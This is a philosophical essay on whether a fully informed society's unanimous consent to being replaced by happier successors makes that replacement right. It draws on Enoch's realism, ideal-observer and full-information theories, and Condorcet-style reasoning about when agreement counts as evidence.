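Ada doesn't have to be a realist to do this. Knutsson, who doesn't think of himself as a realist, explained that an antirealist can apply a moral standard to everybody. Suppose a man says "lying is wrong" to express a feeling, or to encourage people to be honest. Once he has specified what counts as a lie, he can pick out the acts that are wrong by his principle, including lies told by people who reject it. Similarly, we can ask whether utilitarianism would make it right for a dictator to kill everyone out of hatred, even if he has never heard of the theory. An antirealist who calls the replacement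 wrong is expressing her own attitude to what the society does, and she can apply her standard to its conduct even though the society agreed to it.

### Whether agreement can make an act right

Moral realists hold that a consensus about what is right can be mistaken. In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, the philosopher David Enoch asks what would have been true if people's beliefs and practices had been different. Top hats would be in fashion if everyone wore them and thought them stylish, but smoking would cause cancer even if everyone thought it harmless. Enoch thinks discrimination against women would likewise be wrong even in a society where everyone approved of it.

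A realist can still think that agreement matters a great deal. A man may drive off in his neighbour's car because she has agreed to lend it to him, whereas her opinion that people may generally take each other's cars would not make this permissible. The members of the willing society both consent to being replaced and believe that their replacement is right. Their consent may waive every claim they have against being replaced. If that is enough to make the replacement right, their belief is true because they consented, not because they all hold it. If something besides their claims counts, such as an impersonal loss, their consent could be valid and their belief could still be false.

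Much also depends on what "all the relevant facts" includes. If it includes the moral facts, a fully informed society can't be mistaken about them, so Ada must be wrong if she disagrees. But nobody could then tell whether a real society was fully informed without first finding out whether replacement was right. It is more useful to read the phrase as covering only non-moral facts, such as how long the successors will live and whether they are conscious. On that reading, realists can say that the society knows everything relevant and has still drawn the wrong moral conclusion.

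Enoch claims only that his test shows that people ordinarily treat morality as objective in this way, not that realism is true. An atheist can likewise accept that Catholics regard their doctrines as objectively true without believing them. The test also doesn't favour Ada over the society. She can say she is glad she didn't grow up there, because she would have agreed to a terrible mistake, and a member can say he is glad he didn't grow up where Ada did, because he would have wanted to keep the planet from happier beings. Neither remark is absurd like that of the child in a joke Enoch borrows from Christine Korsgaard, who is glad he hates spinach because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. Both speakers seem to think they are answering the same question and that the other has answered it wrongly.

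**Ideal observers and rational agents.** Some philosophers tie moral truth to people's responses but require much more than being informed. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine what things are like for everyone, is consistent, and isn't swayed by passion or by attachment to particular people. The members of the society meet the first condition at most. They might know how many people will die and still not picture the deaths vividly, or they might be carried away by enthusiasm for their successors.

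In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that what a person has reason to do depends on what she would want if she were fully rational. He thought that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. To be fully rational, a person must have the relevant true beliefs, but she must also reason well and make her desires coherent.

On Smith's view, the agreement of everyone *concerned* isn't enough, because all fully rational agents have to converge. If Ada were fully rational and still disagreed, her dissent would count against the supposed convergence as much as dissent from a member of the society. St Jules's argument relies on nobody in the society being left to disagree, but that unanimity has no special authority on Smith's view.

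Even if all fully informed people agreed, their agreement might only reveal what is right, not make it right. In *shameless realism goes robust*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Enoch allowed that a fully rational person might respond negatively to every wrong act, but he denied that her response is what makes the act wrong.

The comments on gwern's forum post *Against utilitarianism* include a related argument by Enoch against the view that informed responses make moral claims true. We have reason to check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to check. The same argument applies to the willing society. If agreement makes replacement right, it is puzzling that the agreement has to be informed. The natural explanation is that ignorant people are more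 likely to get the answer wrong, but that assumes the right answer doesn't depend on what people agree to.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives an example that suggests another explanation. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy. She wants the marriage she imagines, and giving her the facts helps to show whether she wants the one she would get. People can insist on informed agreement for the same reason, since someone who misunderstands the plan hasn't really agreed to it. So a person can demand information without being committed to realism. But anyone who demands it to make the society's moral verdict more reliable is assuming that the verdict could be wrong.

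Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to a standard, such as a person's or a culture's. Enoch observes that if people's responses make moral claims true, both sides in a disagreement may be right. Whether this protects the society from Ada's criticism depends on whose standard counts.

If right and wrong depend on the standard of the people who act, replacement is right for a society that accepts it, and Ada is mistaken to call it wrong for them. But killers whose standard approved of forced replacement would then also act rightly, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks replacement is acceptable only with consent. If right and wrong depend on the standard of the person speaking, the society's members are right to say that replacement is acceptable, and Ada is equally right to say that it isn't.

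Ngo proposed finding out what antirealists usually mean by asking those who reject negative utilitarianism whether a negative utilitarian should destroy the universe. He predicted that they would either say no or complain that the question was ambiguous. If some would say no, as he predicted, they judge other people's acts by the standard they themselves endorse, as Ada does.

### Standing one's ground

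Enoch has also argued that the way people ought to handle disagreements tells against the view that morality depends on our attitudes. Suppose two friends can afford one scoop of ice cream between them. One prefers chocolate and the other vanilla. Neither should insist, and perhaps they should order strawberry. Now suppose they find a stray dog, and one wants to look for its owner while the other wants to torture it. The first friend shouldn't toss a coin or offer to let the other have his way next time. Sepielli, in *Taking Morality Seriously*, a review of Enoch's book of that name, uses the dog to explain the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

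1. When people's mere preferences conflict, they should find an impartial solution, and it is wrong for anyone to insist on getting his way.
2. If moral claims are true only because of people's preferences or similar attitudes, moral conflicts are conflicts of mere preference.
3. In many moral conflicts, a person may stand her ground.
4. So moral claims are not true only because of such attitudes.

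Enoch thinks moral disputes resemble factual ones in this respect. Manne and Sobel explain in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree* that his claim about factual disputes concerns someone who is correct and has better grounds for her view than her opponent, and that he accepts there may be practical reasons to compromise even then. They find it unclear whether he restricts his claim about moral disputes in the same way.

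St Jules's complaint that Ada wants her views to "trump" everyone else's fits a preference, as in the ice cream example, much better than a moral judgement, as in the dog example. If Ada just prefers that the universe look a certain way, there is something selfish about pressing that preference against ten billion people who prefer something else. But if she is judging what is right, she is claiming that the members are mistaken, which isn't a request for special treatment, however many of them there are. The complaint therefore works only if moral disagreement is a clash of preferences. Few people would die for a mere preference, and the members are giving way for the sake of what they believe to be right, so they would probably reject that assumption too.

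The complaint is also a moral judgement about Ada. Someone who says it's worse to disagree than to accept the outcome would presumably think so even if everyone in Ada's society believed the opposite. Enoch makes a similar point about tolerance: a person who thinks intolerance is wrong is usually committed to thinking it objectively wrong. He adds that believing in objective moral truths doesn't settle how to treat people who reject them, and that it may hardly ever be right to tell them "I am simply right and you are simply wrong!"

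#### Objections to Enoch

Manne and Sobel doubt that conflicts of preference generally call for compromise. If you want to eat Brussels sprouts and I want you to eat dog food, you don't have to add some dog food to your sprouts. If I want more stars in the sky and you like it as it is, neither of us has to become indifferent. Enoch's best examples involve people who want to do something together, which gives them a separate reason to compromise. Ada and the society aren't trying to do anything together. So even if her objection were a mere preference, she could go on wishing that humanity would continue.

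They also think that importance explains Enoch's cases better than the difference between preferences and moral views. Suppose two friends plan to spend an afternoon volunteering together, and one thinks it slightly better morally to help a film society while the other favours teaching tennis to troubled youths. This is a moral disagreement, but insisting would be as unreasonable as it is when friends choose between a film and a game of tennis for fun. Now suppose a married couple share their evening meals and the husband wants to add shrimp. His wife may refuse just as firmly whether she finds shrimp disgusting or thinks eating them is wrong. Being able to veto what goes into one's own body matters much more than being able to eat whatever one likes.

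This explanation gives the members of the society a stronger claim than Ada to decide what happens. They have at least as much right to decide whether to have children or die early as to decide what to eat, and Ada has no comparable personal stake. But having the stronger claim doesn't make them right. The husband who gives up shrimp can still think his wife's moral argument is bad.

Sepielli explains the dog case differently. The dog is also a party to the conflict between the friends, because it has an enormous interest in not being tortured. An impartial solution that counts the dog therefore favours looking for the owner. If this is why people may stand their ground, Ada has a much weaker case for doing so than the dog's defender. Once every child has grown up and agreed, nobody in the society needs her to speak for them. Apart from possible people and animals, she could appeal only to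 the loss of humanity itself, which is not a party whose interests she could add to her own.

Expressivists, who think that moral judgements express attitudes such as disapproval, have also replied to Enoch. *On standing one's ground (2014)* defends their right to stand firm in moral disputes, partly by analogy with political ones. A voter who opposes a war doesn't usually think she should support half a war to be fair to its supporters, and it isn't obvious that she needs a theory of objective moral facts to refuse that compromise. If the expressivists are right, Enoch has not shown that realism is true, but Ada can still disagree with the society.

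### When agreement is evidence

If Enoch's conditions for factual disputes also apply to moral ones, Ada may keep her view when she is correct and has better grounds than the people who disagree with her. But the members know all the relevant facts, so she can't have better information. At most, she has reasoned better than all ten billion of them. Enoch told Marshall that deferring to others on moral questions is often justified, although he admits there is something "fishy" about it. Perhaps Ada should conclude that the members are probably right.

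A majority is more likely to be right than a single judge if the judges err independently and each is right more than half the time. This result goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose 101 such judges answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. If all 101 instead copy one source that is right 60% of the time, they always agree but are still right only 60% of the time. If the judges are independent but each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

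So a divided vote can be much better evidence than a unanimous one. Suppose Ada starts out 99% sure that replacement is wrong. If 101 independent judges of this quality vote 61 to 40 that it is right, she should become about 98% sure that it is right. If all 101 say it is right because they copied the same source, her confidence that it is right should rise only from 1% to about 1.5%.

In Dai's variant, almost all humans adopt utilitarianism, but Dai doesn't specify how. They might have come to it separately, from rival religions and philosophies, after hearing the best objections. Or a single book might have converted their great-grandparents, and everyone since might have learned the theory at school. The second history seems far more likely to produce agreement on this scale. If the society had five independent traditions, each right 60% of the time, a majority of the traditions would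 be right about 68% of the time, however many people belonged to them.

People who learn a theory from the same source can still add some support for it by checking it themselves, as students do when they work through the steps of the standard proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. People can check the arguments for utilitarianism too, but many would check them against their judgements about particular cases, such as whether it seems terrible to kill a healthy patient for his organs, and a utilitarian education would have shaped those judgements. The consensus would be better evidence if the society had kept alive a tradition of criticising its own theory, or if some of its schools had taught a rival theory and their pupils had still converted as adults.

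Complete unanimity gives an outsider some reason to distrust a society's judgement. If each of ten billion people independently made a mistake only once in a million times, about 10,000 of them would still get the answer wrong. A group that large would agree unanimously on a correct answer only if the question were extraordinarily easy or people's answers had a common cause, and few moral questions are that easy. Unanimity still makes the society's consent more impressive, because it leaves nobody for the others to override.

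Ada should be just as suspicious of agreement on her own side. In Ngo's thread, Halstead argued that many moral intuitions are best explained by their usefulness to our ancestors rather than by any grasp of moral truth. If nearly everyone outside the society is horrified at the thought of ending humanity because they all evolved an aversion to it, their agreement is more like that of 101 copies than that of 101 judges. Halstead compared moral philosophers who rely on such intuitions to mathematicians who would reject a proof because its result felt wrong. He can't dismiss intuitions altogether, because his own premises, such as that only subjective experience matters, also rest partly on what seems plausible when he imagines a case. But his argument is a good reason not to settle the matter by counting how many outsiders are horrified.

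### Whether full information gives everyone the same view

So far this report has assumed that the society's members know "all the relevant facts" without explaining how they could. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) gives an ordinary reason for thinking that information improves people's desires: a thirsty man stops wanting a drink when he learns that it is poison. Some philosophers have generalised this into the theory that a person's good is roughly whatever she would want to pursue if she understood and vividly imagined every life open to her. Such theories are about a person's good, not about right action. They matter here because the members agree to be replaced on the ground that their successors' lives are better, and people have to understand both kinds of life to compare them from the inside.

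David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. An adviser who is to compare two lives has to learn what each is like, and gwern's reconstruction of the argument separates the ways she could do it:

- **Without living them.** She may miss things that a person can learn only by experience.
- **By living one after the other.** She brings her memories of the first life to the second, so she doesn't experience it as someone would who had lived only that life.
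- **By living each with no memory of the others.** Her verdicts at different times may conflict, and it's unclear which of them is correct.

Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices between lives that would turn someone into different people, such as a religious life and a secular one. Kurt Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article under the same title, sets out two objections. First, a fully informed adviser might care about things the actual person doesn't. To understand how a tactless woman hurts her friends, the adviser needs empathy, but the woman may have none and so be unmoved by advice based on it. Second, such an adviser may be impossible. To fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness, she would have to change so completely between them that she would have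 no settled character on which to base a preference.

The first objection is less of a problem for the willing society than for theories about imaginary advisers, because the society's members are real people who have the information and agree. But acquiring it may have changed them. Suppose the successors never feel envy, boredom or grief. A woman might not be able to fully grasp what that is like without changing how she cares about human life. Ada, who has not been through the change, can reasonably ask why the views it produces should have authority over her. The members can reply that she doesn't know what she is rejecting, but neither she nor they have a neutral standpoint from which to compare the two lives.

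Sobel's doubts also apply to the order in which people learn things. One society might spend years experiencing recordings of the successors' lives and then turn to human history, while another might do the reverse. If early experiences affect how people respond to later ones, the two societies could end up with the same information but reach opposite unanimous conclusions.

Critics have reasonable replies. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that an ideal adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Gwern complains that Sobel requires an adviser who never errs, which no moral theory can supply. People often compare lives tolerably well, and one commenter on gwern's post pointed out that it's easy to prefer a day with a good book to a day of being beaten up by baboons. If the successors' lives were that much better, nobody would need perfect knowledge to see it. Another commenter suggested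 that when a person's well-informed selves would disagree about two lives, the lives may be incomparable.

Norlin also suggests requiring only that a person know everything she is capable of knowing. That seems a sensible standard for the society too, and it is enough for valid consent, but under it we can no longer expect information alone to bring everyone to the same view. Norlin warns against assuming that even full information would give everyone the same perspective.

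A fully informed consensus might not settle what is right, mainly because people also care about what sort of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full-information theories against Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her existing motives. This helps to explain why a fully informed person's judgement could still have authority for her. But one society's ideal may be to stay loyal to human life, and another's may be to outgrow it. Even after each had learned everything it was capable of learning, the first could still unanimously refuse to be replaced and the second unanimously agree to it.
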